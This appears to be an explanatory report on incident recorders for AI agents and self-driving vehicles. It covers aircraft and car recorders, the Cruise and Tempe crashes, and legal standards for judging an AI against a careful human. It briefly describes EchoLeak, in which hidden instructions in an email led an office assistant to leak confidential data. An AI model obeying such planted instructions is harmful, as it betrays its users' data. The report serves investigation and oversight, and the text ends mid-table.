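# Incident recorders for AI agents: what to record so that courts and regulators can compare an AI's conduct with a human's

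## What an incident recorder is for and which questions it must answer

An incident recorder is hardware or software that preserves evidence of what an automated system took in, what it computed and what it did, so that people can investigate after something goes wrong. An incident is an event in which the system's operation causes harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have. The idea comes from the aircraft flight recorder, and *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) extended it to robots. Systems that might now need a recorder range from driverless taxis to software that reads a firm's email and pays its invoices.

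Most of the people who must judge such an incident cannot read code. In a California negligence case, the judge tells jurors that they must "decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation (Justia, *401. Basic Standard of Care*). If a neural network was driving, those jurors may have to compare that person with a machine whose makers cannot explain a given output. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, calls this difficulty "opacity". The law firm Wiggin explains the term as not knowing how or why AI systems produce certain outputs. A recorder cannot eliminate this difficulty, but it can show what went into the system just before it acted and what came out, which narrows the argument a good deal.

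### How an agent works, one step at a time

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools or a machine it controls. Examples include a robotaxi and a program that uses a language model to answer customers and issue refunds.

The refund program and the vehicle both run in a loop. In the refund program, the scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines the developer's standing instructions, the customer's message and any documents that seem relevant into the model input, the exact text and other data that the model gets at that step. The model returns text. Part of it may be a reasoning trace, the working-out that precedes an answer, and part may be a tool call, a request to another program to search, pay or run a command. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the next model input, and the loop starts again. A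 trace is the time-ordered record of all these steps. In the vehicle, cameras and lidar (laser ranging) supply the input. Software turns their readings into a world model, a running list of nearby objects with their types, positions and speeds. It then predicts where those objects will go and steers or brakes in response. The loop repeats a fraction of a second later, when new readings arrive.

An error at any stage of an agent's loop can lead to a bad action. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give the example of a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's order history before advising them. Sometimes the database rejects the request because it has received too many, and the agent falls back on generic advice. The agent never had the order history, but to the customer this looks like poor judgement. Ezell and colleagues sort an agent's errors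 into failures of observation, understanding, decision and action. They say these labels describe observable behaviour and don't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

An ordinary debugging log often isn't enough to tell these failures apart. Developers write it for other developers, in their shorthand, about the faults they expected. For example, researchers found a weakness called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to give away confidential data. Every component might run without an error while this happens, which would leave an error log empty. Ezell and colleagues write that, to diagnose the case properly, investigators need the email as the system ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace. More generally, they advise developers to store by default the complete inputs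 and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers, and to keep track of the exact versions in use. This is already close to a specification for a recorder, since it covers what an outsider would need to check an explanation that nobody had thought of beforehand.

### Three questions and one crash

Investigators have to answer three separate questions: what happened, what the system perceived, and what a human would have done in its place. A real crash shows how much the answers can differ.

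On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a timeline from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The outward events are fairly clear, and a decent street camera could have recorded nearly all of them. A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, knocking her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, 0.78 seconds after she entered its lane, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, with her underneath, and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

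The internal data suggest that the machine kept moving because it had registered a side impact, although a juror who saw only the street camera's footage might well conclude that it had driven on over a person it had detected. The software last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, and it braked because something occupied the road ahead. After the collision, it followed its programmed response to a side impact, which was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Yet her feet and lower legs were in view of the left-hand wide-angle camera from the impact to the final stop. Carrier Management (2024) reported from Exponent's findings that the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

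To establish what the system perceived, an investigator needs both the sensor data and the world model it built from that data, matched in time. In the Cruise crash, the sensors picked up a person's legs, but the world model did not include a person. If only the video had been kept, a plaintiff could have argued that the car saw her, while Cruise could have argued from the world model alone that there was nothing to see.

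Neither half shows what a human would have done. On the dragging, Exponent concluded that an "alert and attentive human driver" would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This conclusion is more believable because it went against the company that had hired Exponent.

The first collision is harder to judge. Cruise stated in a blog post that its vehicle "unavoidably struck her". But Koopman cites Exponent's finding that braking at the moment the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided contact, and its view that a reasonable human driver could not have reacted that fast. These statements are consistent if "unavoidable" means unavoidable for a human driver. Even then, whether a person could have avoided the collision depends on when we start measuring reaction time. The pedestrian had been standing in the next lane, blocked by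 oncoming traffic and in clear sight, for almost two seconds before the other car hit her. According to Exponent, at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation. A recorder that saved only the last second before impact would have left out most of what this dispute is about.

Cruise's dealings with officials afterwards show that a recording achieves little if nobody explains it. The company's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let the "video speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, internet trouble probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Even with a perfect connection, they would have had an answer to the first question but would not have known that the software had registered a side impact.

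### The legal ideas behind the questions

Claims over accidental harm are mostly negligence claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), an injured person in the United States must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts usually judge breach by comparing the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, an imagined individual who takes ordinary care. For drivers, ordinary care includes keeping a lookout for pedestrians and controlling speed, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025). The standard is objective, so it isn't lowered for someone with a history of erratic behaviour. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that it shouldn't be lowered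 for an AI model with such a history, or for the people responsible for the model.

*Liability in the age of AI*, by Enyo Law, notes that English law gives an AI no legal personality, so the AI cannot be the defendant and liability has to fall on a person or a company. A court may therefore ask whether the company designed, tested and supervised the system with reasonable care, and a comparison between the AI and a careful human would be part of the evidence on that question. Some legal scholars would make the comparison itself the test. It is still largely uncertain how English courts will handle this. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how existing law applies to new technology, found no conceptual reason why negligence could not cover AI failures, but no court appears to have applied it to one yet, the Law Gazette reported.

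Conduct is a but-for cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. An injury can have several but-for causes. Quinn Emanuel emphasized that the San Francisco accident would not have happened but for the other driver, but this does not clear the robotaxi, because the dragging also would not have happened without the pullover. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) describes an exception to the but-for test for causes that operate independently and at the same time, each sufficient to produce the harm. If two agents separately send the same secret file to the same stranger, neither agent's operator can escape responsibility by arguing that the other agent would have leaked it anyway.

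The plaintiff has to show only that causation is more likely than not. The notes to the California instruction quote a court's remark that no person can say "with absolute certainty what would have occurred" had the defendant acted otherwise. If the probabilities are even, the plaintiff loses, so missing data can defeat a claim. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, named proof of causation as one of the possible "liability gaps" for AI, but judged the gap more theoretical than real.

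Under product liability, a buyer or bystander who sues a commercial seller generally has to prove that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* distinguishes manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its own design, from defects in the design itself and from inadequate warnings. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise vehicle, so a claim there would most naturally attack the design. To support such a claim, a record has to show that the system worked as its makers intended and that the intended design was defective. In the UK, product liability claims may be unavailable for many software agents, since by Lavy's account strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act does not cover pure software. Claimants would then have to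 rely more on negligence, and so on the comparison with a careful person.

Courts assign liability, while safety bodies look for causes, and their rules often keep them from assigning blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2022) determines the probable causes of an accident and recommends ways to prevent the next one, but does not investigate to settle anyone's rights or liabilities. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors of automated-vehicle incidents with a similar restriction, in a section that the published text marks as not yet in force. An inspector might spend months on a mapping error even if no court would call it negligent. Cruise's car, for example, was already in the outermost lane when it tried to pull over, and a mapping error kept it from registering that. A recorder designed around fault alone would tend to miss such causes.

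### What a human counterfactual must contain

A human counterfactual is a claim about what a human would have done in the system's place. The comparator is the person the claim describes, whether real or modelled. "A human would have stopped" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which human, and drivers differ. The other driver in San Francisco, who was human, braked only after hitting the pedestrian and then fled.

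The claim has to compare the AI and the human in the same situation: the same road, speed and seconds remaining, or for a software agent the same task, deadline and state of the accounts. It also has to rest on the information available at the time, excluding whatever investigators learned later. This is difficult because people and machines take in different things. A driver has no lidar but feels a bump through the seat. The mismatch is worse with EchoLeak, because a person going through the same inbox would have worked from the rendered view, the screen as it appears to a human reader, and might never have seen the hidden instructions in the model input. Giving the comparator the rendered view tests whether a human in that job would have leaked the data, while giving them the model input tests whether the planted text would have fooled a careful reader. An investigator can fairly ask either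 question but has to say which, and the recorder needs to have kept enough to reconstruct both the rendered view and the model input.

The comparison also depends on which person the AI is compared with, starting with that person's skill. The law already varies the standard of care by skill. Doctors, for example, owe their patients the standard of the medical community, which is stricter than ordinary care. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on the American law of agency, which covers people who act on another's behalf. Under that law, an agent's special skills or knowledge help to set the standard. Applied to AI, this would hold a system adapted for a particular field to a higher standard than a general-purpose one doing the same work. A drawback, according to the paper, is that well-resourced developers might avoid building specialised agents and leave the field to companies that would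 build worse ones.

The human's assumed level of attention also needs to be stated. The reasonable person is careful by definition, but a regulator who wants to know whether a fleet makes the roads safer may prefer to compare it with the average across all drivers, including tired and distracted ones. A machine could do better than that average and still fall short of the reasonable person.

Authority, meaning what the person was allowed and able to do, gets less notice than it deserves. A clerk who receives an odd invoice can query it or pass it to a manager. If an agent's scaffold offers only "pay" and "reject", anyone who compares the agent with that clerk would be blaming the model for a limit its developer imposed. An agent can also have too much authority. Ezell and colleagues list giving agents more tools than their task requires as one cause of incidents. The record should therefore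 include the tools and permissions the agent had at that moment, as well as the ones it used.

The standard of comparison is best settled before anyone argues about the result. Koopman complains that Exponent's account of the San Francisco crash kept changing its apparent standard, from a super-proficient robot confident enough to accelerate towards a pedestrian, to an immature robot that could not cope with surprises, to a reasonable human with human reactions, and back to the immature robot. Each standard excused a different part of the vehicle's conduct. The dragging can be judged against a single comparator, an alert driver of ordinary skill. Few people would dispute that such a driver, having just felt an impact and being free to stay put, would have found out what was under the car before moving it. The first collision is harder to judge, because alert drivers differ in how early they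 slow down for someone standing in the next lane. An investigator could at most hope to establish roughly what share of them would have braked in time.

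## What aircraft, vehicle and robot recorders capture

To estimate how many drivers would have braked in time, an investigator needs a record of what those drivers could have seen, but most recorders now in service don't keep one. Their designers assumed a human at the controls and wanted to know how the machine moved, what its crew did and how hard it crashed.

What an investigator can get from any recorder depends on what it samples, how often it samples, what makes it save the data, how long it keeps the data, whether the memory survives the incident and who can read it out.

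### Aircraft recorders

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which samples readings from instruments and controls, and a cockpit voice recorder, which records sound in the cockpit. US airline rules (14 CFR 121.344) require the flight data recorder to capture 88 parameters on turbine airliners built since August 2002, including airspeed, altitude, heading and engine thrust. Quantities that change quickly need more frequent samples, so the recorder samples vertical acceleration eight times a second and heading once. The flight data recorder keeps the last 25 hours of operation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes comparable standards in Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, and member states write them into their own law.

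The list of parameters includes the position of the pilot's controls and, separately, the position of the wing and tail surfaces they move, a distinction that will also matter for AI agents. If the pilot pulled back on the controls and the elevator didn't move, the fault is probably mechanical. With only one of the two readings, an investigator couldn't tell a pilot's mistake from a broken linkage.

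A flight recorder's memory survives a crash because it sits inside an armoured unit. ED-112A, a specification from the European standards body EUROCAE, requires the unit to withstand a shock of 3,400 g, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and 30 days under 6,000 metres of seawater.

The voice recorder adds evidence about the pilots. Its cockpit microphone is usually on the overhead panel between them, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). Besides speech and radio traffic, it picks up engine noise, stall warnings and the clicks of switches, which investigators can use to work out engine speed and the timing of events. Pilots also tell each other what they intend to do and what they have noticed. An aircraft has no better record of what its pilots perceived, although the recording covers only what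 they said aloud.

Neither recorder needs a trigger, the condition that makes some other recorders save their data permanently. The voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and overwrites its oldest sound when the memory is full. A serious crash preserves the recording by cutting the power. After a lesser event, the crew must switch the recorder off, or the next flight will erase the evidence.

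That arrangement failed in July 2017 at San Francisco International Airport. An Air Canada Airbus A320 was cleared to land on a runway but lined up with the parallel taxiway. It descended to 100 feet above the ground and passed over two aircraft on the taxiway before it began to climb. By the time Air Canada's officials learned how serious the event had been, the voice recorder had overwritten the audio from it. National Transportation Safety Board investigators could establish the aircraft's path and found several serious safety issues, but they had no direct evidence of how the crew made decisions, coordinated with each other or perceived their surroundings.

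According to the FAA, the Board listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which a voice recorder had overwritten its data, and had counted at least 14 more by January 2024. In 2018 the Board recommended raising the minimum recording time on new aircraft from two hours to 25. ICAO had already adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016 for commercial aircraft over 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021, and the European regulator applies a similar rule.

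The United States is now catching up in stages. Congress set the first deadline in a 2024 Act, and the FAA's rule of February 2026 added the others:

- Airline aircraft, and airliner types with 30 or more passenger seats, need a 25-hour voice recorder if built on or after 16 May 2025.
- Other heavy aircraft with 29 or fewer seats need one if built on or after 2 February 2027, a date the FAA repeats in a notice to operators.
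- Lighter aircraft that must carry a voice recorder need the longer one if built three years or more after the rule took effect, so from February 2029.

The FAA rule doesn't apply to aircraft already in service, but the 2024 Act requires airlines to refit theirs with 25-hour recorders within six years, according to *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a summary by the regulation-tracking site PolicyRisk. Until then, many airliners will keep only the last two hours of sound.

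The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and in some cases almost nothing more. Voice recorders held only 30 minutes when they were introduced in 1966, but solid-state memory removed that technical limit long ago. The two-hour minimum remained for many years afterward, which is a reason to be suspicious of short retention periods in newer recorders too.

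### The event data recorder in a car

A car's event data recorder (EDR) holds recent readings in temporary memory and copies them to permanent memory only if something sets off its trigger. In the US, 49 CFR Part 563 governs these recorders. According to *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, an EDR's main purpose is to help crash investigators understand a vehicle's kinematics, such as speed, braking and throttle position, just before a serious crash.

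Part 563 defines the trigger by physical force. An event is any crash or similar occurrence that changes the vehicle's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or other restraint that can't be reset, whichever comes first. If an airbag fires, the recorder locks that record against overwriting. Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is on sale, so police or an insurer's expert with legal access can extract the data without the carmaker's help.

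Until now Part 563 has required five seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second. NHTSA's research found that five seconds often missed the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections and when a car left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, which increases the number of readings for each signal from ten to about 200.

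Carmakers were to comply from September 2027, but the 2026 rule postponed this. A quarter of a manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must meet the new requirement from 1 September 2028, half from September 2029, three-quarters from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or finish them in several stages have until September 2033.

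The industry argued for a delay mostly on the grounds that recorders might need new hardware to save the extra data in a crash. If the impact cuts the car's electrical supply, the recorder needs enough reserve power to move its temporary data into permanent memory. More data take longer to write, so suppliers said they might need larger capacitors, with new circuit boards and housings to fit them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minor software work and a little extra memory. NHTSA gave the industry its extra time but kept the 20-second requirement.

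Part 563 applies only to vehicles that have an EDR and does not require anyone to fit one. Campaigners say over 99 percent of vehicles have one, but the carmakers' association warned that the original deadline might have led some manufacturers to disable the function. The data are also limited, since the longer recording will still consist of speed, braking, throttle and similar signals.

UN Regulation 160 covers the recorders of cars and light vans in the countries that apply it. Its text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, excludes from the record the vehicle's identification number, its location, any information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. The exclusions protect privacy, but an investigator can't use the record alone to match the car's braking to a street camera's footage or another car's data.

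The UN is revising Regulation 160. In March 2026 its working group on recorders chose ten samples a second rather than two, according to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that indexes documents on vehicle rules. Manufacturers objected to the burden, but regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing accidents. The draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* would extend the data on collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A version of the proposal on GlobalAutoRegs also makes automatic emergency braking a trigger for recording, which would capture data from some near misses. In February 2026 it was still undecided whether the memory should resist fire, as aircraft recorders have had to do for decades.

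### Why a motion record leaves out the scene

If an ordinary car with a conventional EDR had been in the Cruise robotaxi's place in San Francisco, the recorder would probably have saved nothing. Hitting a 70 kg person at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) slows a 1.7-tonne car by little more than 1 km/h. Full emergency braking slows it by about another 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds. Together these fall short of the 8 km/h change needed to trigger the recorder. Because the trigger is built around the forces on the car's occupants, it can miss a collision that seriously injures someone outside the car.

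The pedestrian entered the lane 0.78 seconds before impact. If the recorder had saved its data, the record would contain one or two readings from that interval at two samples a second, or seven or eight at ten a second. The readings would show the car's speed and whether the brake was on, but not that a person was there, that she had stood in the next lane for almost two seconds beforehand, or that the software had stopped classifying her as a pedestrian. The new 20 seconds of data all come before the impact, so the pullover and the dragging would also be missing.

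The lack of a record of the scene matters most when investigators compare a driver's conduct with what another human would have done. To judge whether the driver reacted quickly enough, they need to know how long after the hazard became visible the driver braked. An EDR records when the driver braked but not when the hazard became visible. Two cars travelling at 30 mph could each brake half a second before hitting a child and record identical data, even if one child ran out from behind a van a second before impact and the other had been standing in full view for five seconds. The first driver may have reacted faster than most people could, while the second was almost certainly not looking.

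For most of the EDR's history this gap was tolerable, because there was usually someone to question after a crash. Drivers can say what they saw, though their accounts may be selective. A self-driving car may have nobody at the wheel. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE, notes that the system "could be the only witness of a collision event". The document sets a minimum list of data for such systems and a common output format, as a supplement to the ordinary recorder.

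### Recording who or what was driving

When a car can drive itself for part of a journey, an investigator first has to establish who was in control. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, requires a separate device for this, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). (The same regulation contains a model of a competent human driver, for use in judging the system's performance.)

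A DSSAD writes a time-stamped entry whenever a listed event occurs, rather than sampling signals at a fixed rate as an EDR does. Listed events include the driver switching the system on or off and the system asking the driver to take over. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, adds collisions and severe failures of the software, sensors or vehicle to the list.

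Each entry holds little data, but it can decide a case. In TRL's example of a crash in Great Britain, if the log confirms that the system was driving, liability would fall on the company legally responsible for the vehicle's self-driving, not on the person in the driver's seat. An EDR couldn't show which was driving, because the brake signal is the same whether the person or the system brakes.

In its comments on the US delay, a vehicle technology group from the engineers' association IEEE urged NHTSA to adopt IEEE 1616.1, its own standard for a DSSAD. The group called such a device a "Scientific Witness" that distinguishes human from machine operation. A log of control changes does make that distinction, but it doesn't show why the system drove as it did. In the Cruise crash, it was undisputed that the computer was driving, so such a log would not have resolved any of the questions that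 were in dispute.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved its first rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and that the vehicle must carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The rules combine the DSSAD's log of events with a brief, detailed recording similar to that of an event data recorder (EDR), and they require considerably more recording of the scene than either.

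According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the event log records the system's activation and deactivation, its departures from the conditions it was designed for, and its fallback responses. A collision or another trigger also starts a time-series record of the vehicle's dynamics and sensor information.

Camera images are the most important addition. An April 2026 correction to the draft rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makes images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. In the San Francisco crash, the seven seconds before the trigger would have covered the pedestrian standing in the next lane. The seven seconds after it would very likely have covered the dragging, provided the impact had set off the trigger.

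It is harder to decide which cameras to record and at what resolution. Experts had still not agreed on a sufficient resolution in June 2026, according to the conference abstract *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo, 2026). According to the abstract, the visual record would probably consist mainly of camera images because of the volume of data, although the driving software itself combines several kinds of high-resolution sensor. In the San Francisco case, the decisive image showed a pair of legs at the side of a wide-angle view. A low-resolution image from the front camera would have met a requirement to record images but would not have shown the legs.

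Notes on GlobalAutoRegs show that in February 2026 the working group also agreed on a definition of "detected objects" for the recorder. A list of detected objects is part of the system's world model. Unlike a conventional EDR, a recorder that stores both the images and this list lets an investigator compare them and find, for example, a person who appears in the images but not in the list.

The rules on storage and access are looser than in aviation. The data may be stored on the vehicle or elsewhere, but they must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, adds that the rules protect the data against unauthorised access and manipulation. Manufacturers also have to supply information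 that helps readers interpret the output. Without it, a court could do little with a column headed "object class 4".

Which events should trigger a recording is still disputed. The existing UN rule for heavy-vehicle recorders saves data when the vehicle decelerates suddenly, when a safety system steps in and at the vehicle's last stop. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), by the carmakers' and parts suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA, argues that none of these reliably indicates a crash, and that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that the vehicle has to store for several months. The associations would prefer to rely on detected collisions, alongside restraint deployment or some new trigger. They have an interest in storing less, but the technical complaint is reasonable, because a lorry brakes hard many times in an ordinary month. Recording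 only collisions would leave out near misses, though, and in March 2026 the working group was still discussing what a near miss is and how recording one would help safety.

The rules aren't yet in force. The forum adopted matching texts under two treaties with different members. Members of the 1958 treaty recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives them six months to object to the regulation, provisionally numbered 185, which then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object. An official involved told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China are outside that treaty and voted under the 1998 treaty, which lets each country decide what to put into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States will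 almost certainly not copy the text. Robotaxis in San Francisco may therefore have no duty to keep these images even after the rules take effect elsewhere.

Work also continues on the EDR, the older device. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* schedules the next stage of the EDR rules for March 2027 and the following stage for November 2028. The group has put off deciding whether an automated vehicle needs an EDR as well as a DSSAD, since much of the data would overlap.

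### The ethical black box for robots

Most robots come under none of these rules. A care robot that knocks over an elderly person, or a toy that frightens a child, may leave no record except whatever its developers kept for debugging. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an ethical black box that would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. The internal states matter most because they let an investigator examine what the robot's software had concluded as well as how the robot moved.

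In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield reports that his project went on to build and test several model recorders, including one for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot used in research and teaching, and one for MIRO, an animal-like companion robot. The team then drafted an open standard for social robots, which interact with people. Anyone may read and implement the standard for free.

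Winfield gave four reasons for a standard. It would help people investigate accidents and near misses, and developers could use the same data to debug and improve their robots. The recorder could also support a function that lets a user ask the robot "Why did you just do that?" Manufacturers could share and adapt a common design, which might create a market for off-the-shelf recorders. Debugging may be the strongest incentive for adoption, because a company gains little from evidence that might be used against it in court but can regularly use a good record to fix its robots.

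The draft covers recording sensor readings, the commands sent to motors and other actuators, and control decisions. Winfield called it incomplete because version 0.1 specifies only which data to save and in what format. It doesn't cover how to protect the data in an accident, who may read them or how long to keep them. The Air Canada investigators lost their evidence in 2017 because the retention time was too short. Winfield invited comments and promised further versions.

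IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups of people, including incident investigators. A designer can use it to specify how much an investigator should be able to find out, and then choose a recorder that provides that information.

### The recorders side by side

| Recorder | What it samples | How often | What saves the data | How much it keeps | How it survives | Who reads it out |
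|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | 88 parameters on newer US airliners | Heading once a second, vertical acceleration eight times | No trigger: it overwrites the oldest data until it stops | 25 hours | Armoured memory unit | Accident investigators, airlines |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech, radio, cockpit sounds | Continuously | No trigger: a power cut or the crew stops it | 2 hours, or 25 on new aircraft | Armoured memory unit; newest designs add a battery | In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board |
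| US car EDR, present rule | Speed, brake, throttle, crash forces | Twice a second before the crash | Speed change of 8 km/h in 150 ms, or an airbag | 5 seconds before the crash | Reserve power to finish writing | Anyone with legal access and a commercial tool |
| US car EDR, phased in 2028–2031 | The same | Ten times a second before the crash | The same | 20 seconds before the crash | More reserve power | The same |
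| DSSAD, UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, takeover requests, failures | At each event | The event itself | Until new entries replace old ones | Memory readable after standard crash tests | Depends on national law |
| DSSAD, 2026 UN rules | The same kinds of event, plus vehicle motion, sensor information and images | At each event, with a time series around a trigger | A collision or other trigger | Images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after, in the draft | On or off the vehicle | Through an interface that follows a public standard |
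| Ethical black box, draft 0.1 | Sensor readings, actuator commands, control decisions | Continuously | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |

### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent that works through software has no speed or braking force to record, but its ordinary business records resemble an EDR's data. A payment log shows that an agent sent £4,000 to a certain account at 14:02, but not which invoice the agent was reading or whether that invoice looked genuine. An investigator who has only the log can't say whether a careful clerk would have paid, just as one who has only the braking curve can't say whether a careful driver would have braked the same way.

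Aircraft recorders log both the position of a control and the position of the surface it moves, which suggests one remedy. An agent's recorder can log each tool call as the model issued it and, separately, what the other program did in response. If the agent requested a refund of £40 and the payment system issued £400, the fault lies outside the model. A log that contained only the £400 would lead investigators to blame the model.

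The idea of a sampling rate applies less well to language-model agents. A car's speed changes continuously, but its recorder measures it only at intervals, so whatever happens between two samples is lost. The Cruise vehicle stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it set off again, and a recorder that took ten samples a second could easily have missed the stop. A language-model agent is easier to record in this respect because it works in discrete steps, and a recorder can keep every model input and output without losing anything in between.

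Choosing a trigger is much harder for software. A crash causes a jolt, but an agent that emails a confidential file to a stranger produces no physical sign and perhaps no error message. The developer could set the recorder to save permanently when the agent does something that is hard to undo, such as making a payment, deleting data or sending a message outside the firm, or when a person steps in to stop it. Such triggers will fire during a lot of normal work, as sudden-deceleration triggers do in lorries. They will also miss kinds of harm that nobody listed, such as bad advice to a customer, which may not involve a payment or a file.

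Recording everything for a fixed time, as aircraft do, is therefore the safer starting point, with triggers used only to keep selected parts for longer. The fixed time has to be longer than people usually take to notice that something went wrong. In aviation, 25 hours covers most cases because a crew normally knows within a day that they had a bad landing. But a firm may not find a wrongly paid invoice until the end of the quarter, and a customer may learn only a year later that the advice was wrong. A retention period of hours or days would be too short for an agent that handles such work, just as two hours was too short for the voice recorder.

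An agent's recorder could also keep a direct counterpart to the DSSAD's log of who was in control. Many software agents ask a person to approve certain actions and carry out others alone, and users can often change mid-task which actions need approval. A record of each change, and of each approval with the name of the person who gave it, would let a court see whether a human had a chance to stop the action. It should include what the approval screen displayed. A manager who clicked "approve" after seeing just a one-line summary of a forty-page contract was only nominally in control, and the entry "human approved" would not show this.

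## Recording what a vehicle or robot perceived

A self-driving car's software brakes or steers based on its world model, which can differ a good deal from the actual street. To trace a bad decision to its source, an investigator needs records of the raw sensor data, the world model, the paths the software predicted for other road users, and the action it chose.

### Four layers of evidence

Raw sensor data (camera images and lidar and radar returns) are the only layer of the record that shows what the sensors picked up before the software interpreted it. If the world model contains no pedestrian, an investigator needs the raw data to tell whether the sensors missed her or the software failed to recognise her. Without them, the investigator also has little basis for estimating what a human driver could have seen.

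The recorded world model shows what the software identified around the vehicle or robot. A useful record gives each object's type, position and speed, the sensor that detected it, and whether the software linked it to anything detected earlier. This last item was central to a fatal crash in Arizona. Without the world model, a video of a person in the road doesn't show whether the car failed to detect her or detected her and kept going.

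Software can also correctly locate a pedestrian at the kerb but wrongly predict that she will stay there. A record of the predicted paths would show that error. Without that record, an investigator would know that the car had detected her but not why it kept its speed.

The record of the chosen action consists of the planned path, the commands to the brakes and steering, and ideally the rule that produced them. It lets investigators distinguish a decision from its execution, as the paired readings in an aircraft recorder do. If only the car's speed survives, they can't tell a software decision not to brake from a mechanical failure.

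These layers differ enormously in size. The Uber test car in the Arizona crash carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar. Rough arithmetic for a car of that kind, using assumed round numbers rather than measurements, gives the scale:

| Layer | Assumed content | Per second | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, uncompressed | 11 two-megapixel colour cameras at 30 frames a second, plus lidar and radar | 2 GB | 7 TB |
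| Raw sensor data, with compressed video | The same sensors, at 1 MB a second per camera | 25 MB | 90 GB |
| World model | 100 objects, 100 bytes each, ten times a second | 0.1 MB | 0.4 GB |
| Predicted paths | Five paths per object, 20 points each, ten times a second | 1.2 MB | 4 GB |
| Chosen action | 300 bytes, 100 times a second | 0.03 MB | 0.1 GB |

Recording the world model, predictions and actions together takes about 5 GB an hour, which fits on a cheap memory card. Storage is a serious constraint only for the raw data, and compressing the video eases it but loses some fine detail.

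### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software made of the woman in the last six seconds:

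| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane | No response |
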